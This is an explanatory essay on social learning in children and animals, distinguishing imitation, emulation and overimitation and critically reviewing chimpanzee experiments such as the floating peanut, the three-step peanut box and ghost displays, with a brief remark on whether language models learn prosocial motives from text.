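# Imitation, emulation and overimitation: what people and other animals copy, and whether language models can inherit human prosociality

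## What can be learned by watching another

Social learning is learning from watching other individuals, interacting with them, or encountering what they have made. Psychologists and biologists have studied it for more than a century, in children and in animals including chimpanzees and budgerigars. Much of their work tries to explain why an individual who watches another do something afterwards does something similar. Imitation, in the strict sense of copying how the other moved, is only one of several possible explanations. The distinction matters because many researchers regard imitation as the ability that lets human techniques and customs build up over generations, and because children acquire manners, skills and perhaps some of their kindness among people who show them how. The problem has recently arisen for language models too, since they learn by predicting what people have written.

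Take a simple case. A woman sits at a table with a wooden box that has a toy inside. She taps the lid twice with a stick, slides back a bolt with her thumb, pulls open a small door and takes out the toy. Then she puts the toy back, closes everything and passes the box to a three-year-old girl who has been watching. The girl may have picked up any of these:

- the place: the front of the box, near the bolt
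- the properties of the parts: the bolt slides, the door swings outward
- the result: the door can end up open and the toy outside the box
- the goal: the woman was after the toy
- the movements: two taps with a stick, then a sideways push of the thumb

She may not learn all of this, and any one item could give her a better start than a child who had seen nothing. So if she gets the toy out, we can infer very little about what she learned by watching.

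### Actions, results and goals

Call and Carpenter (2002), in *Three sources of information in social learning*, divided what an observer can take from a demonstration into actions, results and goals. Most of the field's terms follow fairly directly from that division. (The demonstrator is the individual who performs an action; the observer is the one who watches and may then act.)

*Imitation* is copying the form of another's action, not only its result. The girl imitates if she pushes the bolt with her thumb because she saw someone else push it that way. In the encyclopedia article *Imitation*, Heyes (2024) reports that most researchers now use the word to mean that parts of the observer's body move as the same parts of the demonstrator's body moved, because the observer saw the demonstrator. Around 1900, the sociologist Gabriel Tarde still used the word for any influence of one mind on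 another.

*Emulation* is learning from the results of another's action and achieving them in one's own way. A girl who understands that the bolt has to slide back might hook it with a pencil or tip the box until it moves, without copying the woman's movements. Heyes gives the example of watching another diner move a potato across a plate with a fork. The observer can move her own potato and fork until the two plates look alike, without attending to how the other person holds the fork.

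Suppose the woman's thumb slips, the bolt stays where it is and she gives up. The girl has no successful result to copy, but she may work out what the woman was trying to do and open the door herself. This is *goal emulation*, in which the observer infers the demonstrator's aim and pursues it. Children of 18 months complete actions that an adult has tried and failed to carry out, and the 2014 paper *The direct perception hypothesis* treats this as evidence for goal emulation. But in 2002 Huang, Heyes and Charman showed young children only the objects at the start and end of the failed attempts, hiding the actions in between, and these children produced the intended results about as readily as children who had watched the attempts. Children may therefore be able to work out what to do from the objects' positions, without inferring the adult's aim.

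*Enhancement* requires even less of the observer, who is drawn to a place or an object because another was active there, and copies neither the action nor the result. The girl goes to the bolt because the woman's hand was on it, and she fiddles with it until the door opens. Many boxes can be opened by fiddling, so enhancement is the hardest explanation for experimenters to rule out.

The two taps on the lid do nothing to open the door, so they are an *irrelevant action*. A girl who taps the lid twice before she touches the bolt is *overimitating*, which means copying irrelevant actions along with the useful ones. The name is slightly misleading. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, points out that studies of overimitation have mostly asked whether children copy the useless steps and have paid little attention to whether they copy them as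 movements or as results. Many experimenters would count a girl who raps on the lid with her knuckles as an overimitator, even though she has reproduced the noise and not the movement.

### An overloaded word

In 1896 the zoologist and psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan distinguished copying an action from copying its result. The modern terms date from the late 1980s. In 1987 Michael Tomasello and colleagues found that chimpanzees learned to rake in food with a stick after watching another chimpanzee do it, but did not copy that chimpanzee's two-step technique. The psychologist David Wood used "emulate" in 1989 for children who achieve a demonstrated result by a method nobody had shown them, and in 1990 Tomasello applied the word to what the chimpanzees had done.

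Since then, the term "emulation" has come to cover several things. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, a 2014 study, lists four kinds of emulation that Huang and Charman separated. For the box, these are reproducing the path of the bolt, learning that the bolt can slide, aiming for the same end state (an open door), and adopting the woman's goal. Reproducing an object's path may be closer to imitation than to the other three, since copying the arc of a hammer in somebody's hand is perhaps not very different from copying the arc of the hand. Two researchers who both report "emulation" can therefore disagree about nearly everything an animal has learned.

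Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025), in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, call the terminology a quagmire and sort social learning by the kind of information passed on, which can be know-where, know-what or know-how. Enhancement passes on the first two. *Know-how copying* means learning a technique from others that the observer would not have worked out alone. A *latent solution*, by contrast, is a behaviour that individuals of a species can invent on their own in the right conditions, so a demonstration at most triggers it. Opening a sliding bolt is surely a latent solution for a three-year-old. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, argues that someone living in isolation could discover how to crack a nut with a hammer, but the words of a language are useful only to those who copy them accurately from its speakers.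 Tennie and his co-authors' categories do not match the older terms one to one, because they accept that some kinds of emulation can also pass on know-how.

### Two ways to open one box

The usual test for imitation is the *two-action task*. The experimenter builds a problem with two solutions, and each group of observers sees only one. Heyes illustrates the simplest version with a father and his young daughter. The father picks up a block. On some trials he uses a power grip, with his fingers curled round the block, and on others a precision grip, with his fingertips and thumb. If the daughter uses the power grip more often after seeing it than after seeing the precision grip, she is imitating.

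P(A|A) is the share of observers who use method A after seeing A, and P(A|B) is the share who use A after seeing B. The evidence for copying is the difference, P(A|A) − P(A|B). Anything the two demonstrations have in common, such as an interesting object or a companion who gets food from it, should raise both numbers equally and cancel out of the difference. *Wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons) use social information* describes a field experiment in which the feeding box had a single flap door that an animal could either push or pull. Both methods take the animal to the same spot on the same door, so enhancement should not make it favour the method it saw.

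A two-action task can also separate imitation from learning about objects within one experiment. Heyes and Saggerson let 28 young budgerigars watch a trained bird remove one of two differently coloured stoppers from a food box, either by pulling it up or by pushing it down. An observer that chooses the same colour has learned which object matters, while one that uses the same method has learned something about what to do with it. The budgerigars tended to use the method they had seen. When Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues (2023), in *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, adapted the design for a large New Zealand parrot, they first gave the box to four birds that had seen no demonstration. All four pulled on every trial. A demonstration of pulling would have added nothing, so the team trained its demonstrators only to push. Without such a baseline,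 a researcher can easily credit a demonstration with what the animals would have done anyway.

However, two actions often produce two results. The lemurs' door swings in when pushed and out when pulled, and the budgerigars' stopper drops into the box or comes up into the air, depending on the action. An observer that ignored the demonstrator's body and tried only to make the door or stopper move the same way would also match its demonstrator, and that would be emulation. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) raised this objection to a well-known experiment in which chimpanzees used a stick either to lift a block or to poke it, and suggested that "two-actions/two-results task" would be a more accurate name. The objection seems right, and it applies to any design where someone who saw only the objects could tell the two demonstrations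 apart. It does not apply to the father's two grips, because the block ends up in the air either way.

Some experiments on monkeys resemble the example of the father's grips. Van de Waal and Whiten (2012), in *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques*, gave four groups of vervet monkeys food in film canisters. The demonstrators took the lid off with the mouth or the hands, and one of them also pulled on a rope. All these techniques opened the canister. Mouth opening was the most common overall, but the monkeys used hands and rope significantly more in the groups where a demonstrator had done so. The finding for hands is better evidence that they copied the technique, because a monkey might use the rope simply because it had seen another monkey busy with it. Voelkl and Huber (2007), in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*,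 filmed marmosets that had watched a trained marmoset open a plastic box in an unusual way. A statistical classifier assigned 13 of the 14 observer movements to the demonstrator's type. Comparing the movements themselves is the right way to test whether a technique was copied, although 14 movements is a small sample.

Tennie and his co-authors list three more general ways of separating actions from results. An experimenter can demonstrate an action that has no physical result, such as a gesture. In a *ghost display*, the object moves as it would in use, but no one is seen moving it. An experimenter can also break the usual link between the action and its result. If the woman draws back the bolt with a magnet and then pockets the magnet, a girl who still opens the door cannot have done it by copying the woman's movement.

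A second weakness of many two-action tasks is that they use actions most animals already perform, such as pushing and pulling. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012) argue in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* that an observer which matches a familiar action may only have recognised it and produced its own version in a new setting. That adds nothing to its repertoire. Copying a movement it had never made would, but simple puzzle boxes seldom require one.

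### What is copied, and why it is reproduced

These designs all test what information the girl copies, not why she copies it. Even if one showed beyond doubt that she copies the movement of the woman's thumb, she might do so because she wants the toy and trusts the method, because she likes the woman and enjoys acting like her, or because her hand simply follows what she has just seen.

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, provides terms for distinguishing the two. In a standard account of decision-making, a chooser relies on a transition function, which holds beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The belief that sliding the bolt opens the door is part of the transition function, while the value placed on the toy is part of the reward function. A demonstration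 mostly informs the transition function, and the observer then acts on wants it already had.

That explanation is incomplete, since children also copy people who get nothing for what they do. Rigoli reviews two established explanations for such copying. One is that seeing a movement automatically triggers the same movement. The other is that copying is socially rewarding, because it helps people bond with the demonstrator or show that they belong. Rigoli adds a third possibility, that observers adopt the demonstrator's ends as their own. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment with children aged three to five. At first, offering a plastic disc as a prize did not improve their performance on a task, but it did after they had watched other children receive discs. Nobody had paired the discs with anything valuable, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want them for their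 own sake. However, a child might still have guessed that something adults hand out must be useful.

*Reward learning*, or reinforcement learning, is changing behaviour according to how good its outcomes are for the learner. The reward can be external, like food or praise, but the brain can also generate it. Very young children seek out novelty and surprise even when there is no other reward, and matching somebody else's behaviour could be rewarding in the same way. *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* (Triesch, 2013) describes how that might work. The learner first watches a tutor and builds an internal model of what the tutor's behaviour looks or sounds like. It then acts, and an internal signal rewards it according to how well that model encodes what its own actions look or sound like, so the reward grows as its behaviour gets closer to the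 tutor's. This is a coherent hypothesis about how reward learning alone could lead a learner to copy form exactly. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related mechanism for human choices.

"Imitation" describes what passes from demonstrator to observer, and "reward learning" describes a process that changes what the observer does, so the two can occur together. An individual can imitate because of reward, or perhaps without any. Reward can also lead two individuals to behave alike when neither has learned from the other. For example, two children, each alone in a room with the same kind of box, will probably both end up sliding the bolt because that gets them the reward.

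Testing motive requires separate experiments, which keep the information fixed and change what the act brings. Rigoli describes a clear case in rats. Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual signal came before sugar water, then spoiled the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that makes rats ill. Next, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the signal. The rats still pressed it, which suggests that they wanted the signal for itself and not because it predicted sugar. An experimenter could test the girl's motive in the same way, by taking the toy out in front of her or leaving her alone in the room, and seeing whether she still taps.

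Tennie, Call and Tomasello note in their 2012 paper that apes that do not copy actions might lack the skill, the motivation or both. Apes that people have raised or trained at length sometimes do copy actions, and one interpretation is that other apes could too but aren't motivated to.

The distinction also applies to *prosociality*, which means acting to benefit others, whatever the motive, as in helping, sharing and comforting. A boy who has watched his mother comfort a crying baby may have learned how to comfort one, but whether he does so the next time a baby cries depends on what he wants. He may have wanted babies to stop crying before he watched her. The same doubt applies more strongly to a language model, which may have learned from text how kind people talk without learning to want to help others.

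To interpret an experiment on copying, a reader therefore needs to know which of the available information (place, properties, result, goal or movement) the observer's behavior reflected, and whether the observer would have done the same without a demonstration. The reader also needs to know what external or internal gain the observer stood to make, and whether it would have continued without that gain.

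## What chimpanzees take from a demonstration

The view that apes emulate and people imitate comes largely from two experiments with rakes. In the first, a 1987 study by Tomasello and colleagues, the successful observers were chimpanzees aged four to six. They learned to use the rake but did not copy the two-step movement the demonstrator used when the food was hard to reach.

Katherine Nagell, Raquel Olguin and Tomasello followed this up in 1993 with a rake that could be used in two ways, one more efficient than the other. Each chimpanzee and each two-year-old child watched a person use one method. The children mostly used the method they had seen. The chimpanzees tried various methods, and the mix was much the same whichever demonstration they had watched. In the notation of the two-action task, P(A|A) − P(A|B) was large for the children and close to zero for the chimpanzees. Children who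 had seen the less efficient method stuck to it and did worse than the chimpanzees that had seen the same demonstration.

The rake results are fairly good evidence that the chimpanzees did not copy the method, but weaker evidence of what they learned instead. An animal that had only become interested in the rake might have behaved the same way. To show emulation, an experimenter needs to let observers see a result without any action they could copy, then test whether they achieve it by an action of their own.

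### A peanut at the bottom of a tube

Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings Using the Floating Peanut*, tested chimpanzees with an upright plastic tube, 25 centimetres long and closed at the bottom. A peanut lay inside, out of reach, and a drinking spout was within a metre. To get the peanut, a chimpanzee had to spit mouthfuls of water into the tube until the peanut floated to the top. In an earlier study, only seven of 44 chimpanzees had worked this out alone. All seven did so in their first or second trial, although every animal had at least four.

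All the chimpanzees in the new experiment had failed alone, over two to ten trials. Thirteen of them then shared a cage with a chimpanzee that knew the solution, and watched it spit water into the tube and take the peanut. The other 14 shared a cage with a chimpanzee that did not know the solution, and a person outside the cage poured water into the tube from a bottle. The companion took the peanut when it rose. Afterwards each observer had up to two trials alone with the tube and the spout. Five of the 13 and three of the 14 succeeded by spitting. Both groups did significantly better than they had without a demonstration.

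The three successes after the bottle demonstration cannot be imitation. These observers had no bottle, so they could not copy what the person had done, and nobody had shown them spitting. They saw water go in and the peanut come up, and thought of spitting themselves. They might have done so without the demonstration, but this is unlikely because no animal in the earlier study succeeded after its second trial.

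The effect of the demonstrations is less clear. Chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration fetched water and spat it into the tube about as often as the others. Perhaps the observers learned that adding more water was worthwhile. Tennie and colleagues had given both groups a companion and a visible goal, because experiments with ghost displays, which usually lack them, had produced mixed results in chimpanzees. Success after the bottle demonstration could therefore depend on seeing the result, recognising that someone wanted the peanut, or both.

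We can learn much less from the experiment about whether seeing the spitting helped. The success rate was 38% with the full demonstration and 21% with the bottle, and the difference was not statistically significant. With three successes in the bottle group, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would have given a significant result only if at least nine of the 13 chimpanzees in the other group had succeeded, which is more than three times the bottle group's rate. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points in favour of the bottle to 47 points in favour of the full demonstration. If the observed rates were the true ones, an experimenter would need about 110 chimpanzees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

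So the experiment found no difference, but it could have detected only a very large one. Tennie and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot rule out action copying. Their main claim, that emulation is enough to explain both sets of successes, is sound. These chimpanzees also already spat, so even a capable imitator would have had little to gain from seeing it done.

### Inventing the same thing again

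If captive chimpanzees can work out an action missing from a demonstration, wild chimpanzees may be able to do the same. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) sets out the hypothesis that great ape cultures consist largely or entirely of latent solutions, which are behaviours that individuals can work out without copying. The rival view is that apes copy at least some of their techniques from one another.

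Suppose one chimpanzee discovers that it can fish termites out of a mound with a stem. Its companions then spend more time at the mound, handle discarded stems and see insects come out on them. This makes each of them more likely to discover termite fishing, and after some years the whole group does it, while a neighbouring group in which no chimpanzee made the discovery does not. This difference between the groups depends on social learning, although no chimpanzee has copied a technique. The hypothesis also implies that no ape tradition could become more elaborate than what a single ape could invent under favourable conditions. Human techniques can become more elaborate than what one person could invent, because people copy them accurately enough to preserve steps that nobody would rediscover.

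The main evidence comes from captive apes that develop behaviours found in wild apes without having seen them. Researchers have reported this for gorillas preparing nettles and chimpanzees scooping algae. These findings show that apes can acquire such behaviours without copying, but wild apes may still learn them by copying. Similarly, knowing that a child could discover how to use a spoon does not tell us how most children learned.

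The usual counter-evidence comes from experiments in which researchers start a tradition themselves. Whiten and van de Waal (2018), in *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, review experiments in which researchers teach one animal in each of two groups a different way to get food from the same device, then record what spreads. Other experiments simulate how a technique passes between generations by having animal B learn from A and then demonstrate for C. Chimpanzees can pass on alternative techniques in both kinds of experiment.

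Defenders of latent solutions reply that chimpanzees could have invented either technique, so the trained animal only influenced which one they used. They were right that chimpanzees could invent both techniques for one device, the Pan-Pipe. A small control group had failed to operate it, but a later study found chimpanzees that used both techniques without having seen them. However, this does not explain why observers favour the technique they saw. Copying either the device's movements or the demonstrator's would explain that preference.

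Observations of wild chimpanzees also leave open whether they copy movements. Whiten and van de Waal report that young females watch their mothers fish for termites for longer than young males do, and master the skill up to a year earlier. Daughters also insert their stems to about the same length as their mothers, while sons do not. An interest in termite mounds alone seems hard to reconcile with this match between mothers and daughters. But a daughter could match her mother by noticing how much of the stem disappears, without attending to how her mother's hand moves.

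More recently, Nora Slania and colleagues followed 28 wild chimpanzees in Uganda and recorded 366 cases of peering, in which one animal closely watches another. The chimpanzees peered at 69 behaviours, most of them to do with food. Earlier researchers had counted only two of the 69 as cultural. According to the Max Planck Society's *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture*, the team could not test directly whether peering caused learning. The study is good evidence that young chimpanzees pay attention to much more than tool use.

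### Copying a movement that does nothing

A more direct way to look for imitation is to demonstrate a movement that has no physical effect, as Tennie and colleagues did in their 2012 experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They trained a dominant male called Mawa to turn round, stand on all fours and press his rear against a wooden board. An experimenter then secretly released a peanut from a remote-controlled dispenser. Chimpanzees often present their rears to one another, so the movement was familiar, but they do not normally do it to boards.

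Eight chimpanzees watched Mawa, and seven others saw an untrained chimpanzee receive peanuts without doing anything. Only Baluku, an eight-year-old male, reliably performed the movement. He began on the first day, after three demonstrations, and looked back at the board as if waiting for the peanut. In follow-up sessions he earned all eight available rewards. When Mawa later presented to a person holding banana, Baluku copied that too. The other six observers in that experiment kept to their usual begging gestures.

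A year later the researchers tried a movement that chimpanzees do not make. Mawa squatted, raised both forearms and placed one hand over the other with the palms towards his face. The team called it "chimpanzee praying". Baluku could watch 170 demonstrations across three experiments and never did it. Two other males joined him for the last 45 and did not do it either.

This fits the idea that chimpanzees can at most use a movement they already know in a new setting. But it is weak evidence of a general inability, because it comes from only three animals, and an earlier experiment by Tomasello and colleagues with a novel begging gesture also used a small number. Baluku also had a reason to ignore the praying. Presenting had earned him food the year before, and he kept presenting to the person and to the new boards. An animal may see no need for a new method if it thinks it already has one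 that works.

Watching a demonstration can also limit what chimpanzees try. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, a 2024 study, researchers let some chimpanzees watch another drink through a straw, then gave them a reward inside a U-shaped tube. These chimpanzees were less likely than a control group to try poking the straw into the tube. Apparently, they had learned that the straw was for drinking, which made it harder for them to find another use for it.

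### "Do as I do" and apes raised by people

Untrained apes may fail to copy because they see no reason to, and training might give them one. In a "Do as I do" test, a trainer first rewards an ape for copying a set of actions on a command such as "Do this!", then gives the same command with other actions. Keith and Catherine Hayes used this method in the early 1950s with Viki, a chimpanzee they had raised in their home. In 1995 Deborah Custance, Andrew Whiten and Kim Bard published a more controlled version with two young chimpanzees raised by people in a nursery. In both studies, the chimpanzees recognisably copied some of the actions they had not been trained on.

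Tennie and colleagues point out that such copies are rough by human standards. The apes also copy actions directed at an object or a part of the body better than gestures directed at neither. That could mean they are still partly learning about results, such as a hand ending up on the head.

It is also hard to show that an action is new to an ape. Richard Byrne and Joanne Tanner studied a nursery-raised gorilla whose earlier behaviour they knew almost completely. Several of the actions she copied would have counted as novel by the standards of previous experiments, but Byrne and Tanner found from their records that she already had all of them in her repertoire. She may have recognised which of her existing actions was closest to the one demonstrated and produced that. No other claim of novel copying by a great ape had come with such a full record of the animal's earlier behaviour, so the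 same explanation might apply to all of them.

Living with people might give apes an ability to copy that they otherwise lack, teach them that copying people is rewarded, or make them attend to people for longer. The "Do as I do" results do not distinguish between these possibilities. They do show that some apes can at least roughly match an action they have seen when asked to, which makes it harder to attribute every failure by an untrained ape to a lack of skill. Untrained apes are still the better guide to what wild chimpanzees do, because nobody rewards wild chimpanzees for copying.

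### A box that no chimpanzee opened alone

The latent solutions hypothesis makes the risky prediction that apes should not learn from others a technique they could not have invented themselves. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction, which required a problem that chimpanzees would want to solve but would not solve by trial and error. The study involved 66 chimpanzees in two groups, living in large forested enclosures at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia.

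Each group got a box of peanuts. To make it work, a chimpanzee had to:

- fetch a wooden ball
- pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring
- put the ball into a hole in the drawer and let the drawer go back in.

The boxes stood in the enclosures for three months with about 75 balls scattered around each, and no chimpanzee solved the problem. The animals were clearly interested, and each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. (Thieves later stole much of the video, so the record of hundreds of attempts relies partly on the researchers' memory.) The boxes then stayed for another eight months under looser supervision, and the caretakers never found a ball inside.

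Next, the researchers took one adult female from each group aside for eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes and taught her to use the box. Neither female understood it immediately, even when a person worked the drawer for her. Once both could use it well, the team ran 39 two-hour sessions in each group over two months. The trained females operated the box 1,970 and 3,453 times, and 14 other chimpanzees learned to do it. All 14 had been within a metre and a half of at least nine successful attempts before their own first success. Rachel learned after nine, but Renate was present for 406 and never learned.

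The before-and-after comparison is already striking. To connect the learning more closely to the watching, the team used *network-based diffusion analysis*, a statistical method that tests whether a behaviour spreads along the links between individuals. Here the links were records of who had been close enough to see whom succeed. The calculation needs only the order in which the animals learned. In simplified form, it gives an animal that has seen n successes a learning rate of

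1 + s × n

relative to a similar animal that has seen none. The number s measures how much each observation helps. If s is zero, watching makes no difference, and knowing who watched whom does not help to predict who learns next. The researchers look for the values of s that best fit the actual order.

If only two chimpanzees have yet to learn, and one has seen ten successes and the other none, each has an even chance of being next when s is zero. When s is 0.461, the one that watched learns at 5.61 times the other's rate and has about an 85% chance of being next. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated a 95% confidence interval for s with a lower limit of 0.461 and no upper limit. The model in which the animals learned alone had 0.6% of the statistical support.

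They also divided the learning into two stages, starting to handle the box and then solving it. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes were faster at both. Enhancement could easily explain why they started sooner, but it explains less well why they then solved the box faster, since an animal already handling the box no longer needs anything to draw it there.

The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 18.5% to 100% for the share of learning due to social transmission. The method relies on associations, and a chimpanzee that is especially keen on peanuts may both spend more time near the box and try harder to open it. The setting also changed in the second phase, when the box hung on the mesh beside the indoor quarters and a person put the peanuts into it by hand. It would be surprising if the new setting alone had produced 14 learners after 11 months in which no chimpanzee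 had learned, but the experiment can't rule this out because no group encountered that setting without a trained demonstrator.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the chimpanzees copied the demonstrator's actions. Chimpanzees pull, carry and push things anyway, so only the sequence was new to them. An observer might have learned only that balls matter and that the drawer has a hole. It might have learned that a ball goes into the open drawer before the drawer closes, and then done each step in its own way. Or it might have copied the demonstrator's movements. All the observers saw the same method, so we can't calculate P(A|A) − P(A|B). A better test would have used two demonstrators who put the ball in differently, one by hand and one by mouth.

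Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that their findings suggest know-how copying, but that further studies must determine whether simpler forms of social learning were enough. Van Leeuwen told Scientific American that chimpanzees can copy something outside their "immediate zone of solutions". That is reasonable if "copy" means acquiring a solution from others. Know-how copying in that sense does not require imitation, because a chimpanzee could instead learn the order of the results. The experiment is a serious problem for the claim that ape traditions contain only latent solutions, but it does little to challenge the emulation account of the rakes and the peanut. A defender of the latent-solutions claim could still say that some chimpanzee would have found the solution eventually, though a longer baseline makes this less plausible.

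### Why nut cracking has not settled the matter

Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts by placing them on a hard surface and striking them with a stone or a piece of wood. Many researchers regard this as too complicated for a chimpanzee to invent, so it seems like an ideal test of whether chimpanzees copy what they see.

Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, gave a group of 13 zoo chimpanzees macadamia nuts, a log as an anvil and a wooden hammer on a steel rope. They added information in stages, with five sessions for each. The chimpanzees first had only the materials, and then found nuts already split on the anvil. Next they could watch a hammer on a fishing line drop onto nuts, and in the last stage they could watch a person crack nuts by hand, usually 30 per session. No chimpanzee tried to crack a nut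 with the hammer at any stage.

None of the chimpanzees invented nut cracking, though some might have if it were a latent solution. The person's demonstration didn't help either, although it should have if chimpanzees learn the skill by imitation. Neadle and colleagues draw no firm conclusion for either side, and the details of the group support their caution. The chimpanzees were 31 years old on average, whereas field researchers think chimpanzees learn to crack nuts between about three and a half and ten. Only nine of them watched the person. The males had found that they could crack macadamias with their teeth, so they had little reason to use a hammer.

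Koops, Soumah and colleagues (*Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, 2022) studied wild chimpanzees at Seringbara in Guinea, where nut cracking is absent. They provided palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, palm nuts already cracked, and another kind of nut with stones. Parties of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but none cracked a nut. The researchers consider this consistent with nut cracking being a product of social learning.

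The Guinea experiment is consistent with that, but it rests on only 11 explorations, and critics objected that these chimpanzees may never have wanted the nuts. The three-step box avoids this objection, since its users plainly wanted peanuts. The Guinea experiment also had no second phase with a demonstrator, so it could not show that the chimpanzees failed because they had no one to learn from.

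For nut cracking, the hypothesis that chimpanzees need to copy is easier to refute than the latent solutions hypothesis. One untaught chimpanzee that cracks nuts would show that copying is unnecessary, and Tennie, Call and Tomasello mention an animal in another study that may have done this. But no number of failures can strictly prove that chimpanzees can't invent the technique, because the next one might be younger, hungrier or luckier. This is a weakness of the latent solutions hypothesis as a scientific claim. Its defenders can improve it by saying in advance how many motivated animals would have to fail, and over how long, before they gave it up.

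### Grass in the ear

In almost all these experiments the observer can get food, so a chimpanzee that ignores the demonstrator's method may care only about the food. Behaviour that brings no food may show whether chimpanzees ever adopt an act for some other reason.

In 2010 a female called Julie at the Chimfunshi sanctuary began to leave a blade of grass hanging from her ear. Seven others in her group took up the habit, and it outlasted her. *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* (Van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues, 2025) describes a second case, which began in August 2023 in a different group of eight. Researchers first saw it in a male called Juma, and four others followed within a week. Later that month they saw Juma with grass hanging from his rectum, and five more chimpanzees had done the same by early October. Among the 136 chimpanzees in the sanctuary's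 other groups, the researchers saw only two with grass in their ears, both in Julie's old group, and none with grass in their rectums.

The team again applied network-based diffusion analysis, which strongly favoured social learning. But this time the network recorded only which chimpanzees belonged to the same group, not who had watched whom, so the result shows little more than that the cases clustered in one group. Anything else its members shared, such as an itch, could produce the same pattern, although neither the researchers nor the vets saw signs of infection or discomfort.

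Social learning is still the most likely explanation, given how odd the habits are and how quickly they spread. The habits are weak evidence of imitation, because a chimpanzee could see grass hanging from a companion's ear and use its own method to get the same result. They are better evidence about motive, because no one rewarded these chimpanzees with food and the grass had no obvious use. At least some chimpanzees therefore seem willing to take up a pointless act they have seen a companion do.

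## Ghost displays: objects that move with no one moving them

Experimenters use ghost displays to separate a result from the movement that normally produces it. Typically, someone out of sight pulls a clear fishing line attached to the door of a food box, and the observer sees the door slide aside and uncover the food. Other versions use a motor, or a computer that highlights pictures on a screen. Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*, date the method to the 1970s and its name to 2002.

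An observer that learns only from results should do as well after a ghost display as after a live demonstration. One that relies on copying movements has none to copy, so it should do worse, perhaps no better than an observer that saw no demonstration. If the door can move in two directions, the experimenter can also check whether observers move it the way they saw it go, which is the more informative measure.

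Some ghost displays are less ghostly than the name suggests. When Neadle and colleagues dropped their hammer onto nuts, a keeper steadied it first.

### A door that slides left or right

In 2003 Emily Klein and Thomas Zentall showed pigeons a screen that slid to one side by itself, with no other pigeon there. The birds then tended to push the screen in the same direction. This result prompted Lydia Hopper, Andrew Whiten and colleagues to try something similar with apes. Their 2008 study used the Slide-box, an acrylic cube with a small opaque door across the front. Pushing the door either way uncovered a hole with the same reward in it.

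The study involved 40 chimpanzees in Texas and 40 Scottish children aged three to four. Some watched a companion push the door. Others saw it move by itself, with or without a companion present. After a live demonstration, both species pushed the door in the demonstrated direction at least 99% of the time. After a ghost display, both species matched the direction on their first attempt, but only the children kept matching. In the University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees and children* (2008), Hopper called this the first evidence that chimpanzees can learn from results alone if the task is simple enough.

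The chimpanzees' first attempts are fairly good evidence of emulation, since they had seen no one push the door. Their later attempts are harder to explain. They had evidently learned the direction, because they used it once, but they may then have forgotten it, or found that the other direction worked too and had no reason to prefer either. The chimpanzees that had watched a live demonstrator could also have found that both directions worked, yet they stuck to one. So the live demonstration may have affected how willing they were to keep using what they had learned, as well as what they learned.

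The live group in Hopper, Lambeth and Schapiro's (2012) *An Evaluation of the Efficacy of Video Displays for Use With Chimpanzees* had only eight chimpanzees. All eight opened the box, and seven matched the demonstrated direction on their first attempt. Chance alone would produce at least seven matches out of eight about 3.5% of the time, so seven is just enough for a significant result on a one-sided test. If chimpanzees really matched a ghost display three times in four, an experimenter with eight animals would still see fewer than seven matches in about 63% of experiments, and might conclude that chimpanzees learn nothing from ghost displays.

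In the 2012 study, six of the 12 chimpanzees that got the box without any demonstration opened it, so simply opening the box after a ghost display is weak evidence of learning.

### A stick instead of a door

A year before the Slide-box study, Hopper and colleagues tried a ghost display with the device in which a chimpanzee uses a stick to lift or poke a block. The chimpanzees learned from a live demonstrator but not from the ghost display. *Dissection of observational learning among chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Hopper, 2008) therefore reports emulation with only one of the two devices.

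In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues use failures of this kind to argue against the view that children imitate and chimpanzees emulate. If chimpanzees attend mainly to what objects do, a display that shows this should be enough for them. This counts against the strict claim that chimpanzees learn only from results, but it does not show that they copied the movements when they could see them, because a live demonstrator adds more than movements.

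Children also have trouble learning to use the stick from a ghost display. In *Observational learning of tool use in children*, Hopper, Flynn and colleagues (2010) had children learn the technique from a demonstration and then demonstrate it for the next child. It passed along a chain of 20 "generations" unchanged, whereas only one child discovered it in a comparable group that had no one to watch. But in two ghost conditions, children succeeded less often than those who had watched someone use the device, and they did not consistently use the method they had seen. A chimpanzee's failure with the same device is therefore poor evidence of a difference between the species.

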